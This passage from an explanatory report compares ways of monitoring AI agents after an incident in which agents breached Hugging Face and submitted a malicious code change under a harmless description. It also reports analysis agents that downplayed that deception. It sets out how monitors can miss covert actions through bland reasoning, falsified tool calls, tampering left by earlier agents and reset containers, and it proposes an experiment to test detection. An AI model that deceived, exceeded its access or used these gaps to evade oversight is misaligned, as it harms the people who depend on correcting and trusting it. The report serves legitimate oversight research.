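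GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. For example, one analysis agent didn't make clear that submitting a malicious code change to Hugging Face under a harmless description was deceptive. When METR asked another analysis agent to review the case, it suggested that the first agent's account might have made the behaviour sound too concerning.

Some of the transcripts came from GPT-5.6 Sol itself, including 122 in the larger set that OpenAI supplied. METR found no sign that its analysis agents had lied, but it isn't confident that it would have noticed. A lab could reduce this risk by also using a model from another developer. An open-weight model, like the one Hugging Face used, would keep sensitive transcripts inside the lab.

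A lab should also measure how much its readers miss. One way is to plant falsified calls in copies of real transcripts and count how many the model finds. Another is to have two models search separately. If one finds 96 falsified transcripts, the other finds 90, and 80 appear on both lists, the estimated total is

96 × 90 / 80 = 108

The models found 106 between them, so about two would remain if their mistakes are unrelated. If both models overlook the same subtle cases, more will remain.

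Models would also do better with less to read. Ordinary software can match most records, so a model would only need to read the differences and the parts of the transcript around them. A person could then check much more of the model's work.

### Would it be cheaper to read the agent's reasoning?

OpenAI claims that its current monitoring of model reasoning would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face, so a lab might reasonably ask whether it needs outside records at all. Transcripts already exist, and a monitor that reads them can detect a plan before the agent does anything that another system could record. Transcripts also take up less space. In the cluster described earlier, the agents would produce about 40 GB of new text a day, compared with 2,500 GB of kernel records.

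The claim is probably right about July, given how openly the agents wrote. OpenAI also tested a separate system on transcripts from the incident. In that system, a second model reviews an agent's riskier tool calls, and it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

But OpenAI made the estimate with hindsight and published no false-alarm rate with it. Alarms also help only if someone acts on them, and in June staff let a run continue after an alarm.

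The claim also depends on three assumptions about the traces. The first is that the monitor receives all of them, but container resets had removed some activity from the transcripts METR read.

Another is that agents write down what they intend. METR suggests that the agents may have been unconcerned about their reasoning because OpenAI tries not to train models on it. That could change if training even accidentally rewards a model for reasoning that looks harmless.

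The last assumption is that the commands in the transcript are the ones that ran. In July, the monitor could have relied on the agents' reasoning and visible preparations even where a tool call was false. But if an earlier agent had already tampered with the machine, a later one could have used the technique without preparing anything in its own transcript. If the later agent's reasoning had also been bland, the monitor would have seen only a harmless command. A record from outside the machine could have shown that this was not the command that ran.

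Outside records can't reveal a plan or an action that none of them covers. A lab therefore has good reason to use both methods, but nobody yet knows how much each one adds.

### An experiment to compare them

A lab could test this in a sealed cluster with dummy checkpoints. It would run 10,000 ordinary jobs, including many administrative tasks such as repairing machines and moving files. It would mix in 800 runs that include a covert action, 200 in each of four conditions.

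| Condition | Agent's reasoning | Commands in the transcript | Outside records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Candid | True | Complete |
| Guarded | Bland | True | Complete |
| Falsified | Bland | False | Complete |
| Uncovered | Candid | True | Missing the action |

The testers' own software would substitute the false commands, so no agent would have to learn to do this. A separate team would design the covert actions and keep them secret from the people who built the monitors.

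One monitor would read only the transcripts, including the reasoning, another would only compare the transcripts' commands with outside records, and a third would combine the two methods. Each monitor's threshold would be set in advance on other runs, with a target of no more than 20 false alarms in the 10,000 ordinary jobs. Without a common limit, a monitor could look better just by raising more alarms.

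With 200 runs per condition, the lab would have about an 80% chance of distinguishing a monitor that catches 80% of covert actions from one that catches 90%. The ordinary jobs would give a fairly good but imperfect estimate of the false-alarm rate. Even if a monitor raised no false alarms in 10,000 jobs, its true rate could be as high as 0.03%, or 30 false alarms a day in a lab with 100,000 daily runs.

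The lab should also record how early each alarm came. Cai and colleagues propose giving more credit for early detection, for example with a weight that falls steadily from 1 at the start of an attack to 0 at the end. An alarm halfway through copying a checkpoint would then earn half credit. They also recommend reporting results separately for each type of action, because a detector can have a good average and still always miss one type. To compare the resources detectors use, the lab would add up computing, storage and the hours analysts spent on alarms.

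The transcript reader would probably do best in the open and uncovered conditions, and would catch those runs earlier and at lower cost. Comparing records should do best in the falsified condition. The guarded condition is harder to predict, because a plain copy command can look suspicious even when the reasoning around it is unremarkable. If the transcript reader also caught most of the guarded and falsified runs, a lab would have little reason to pay for kernel records on every machine.
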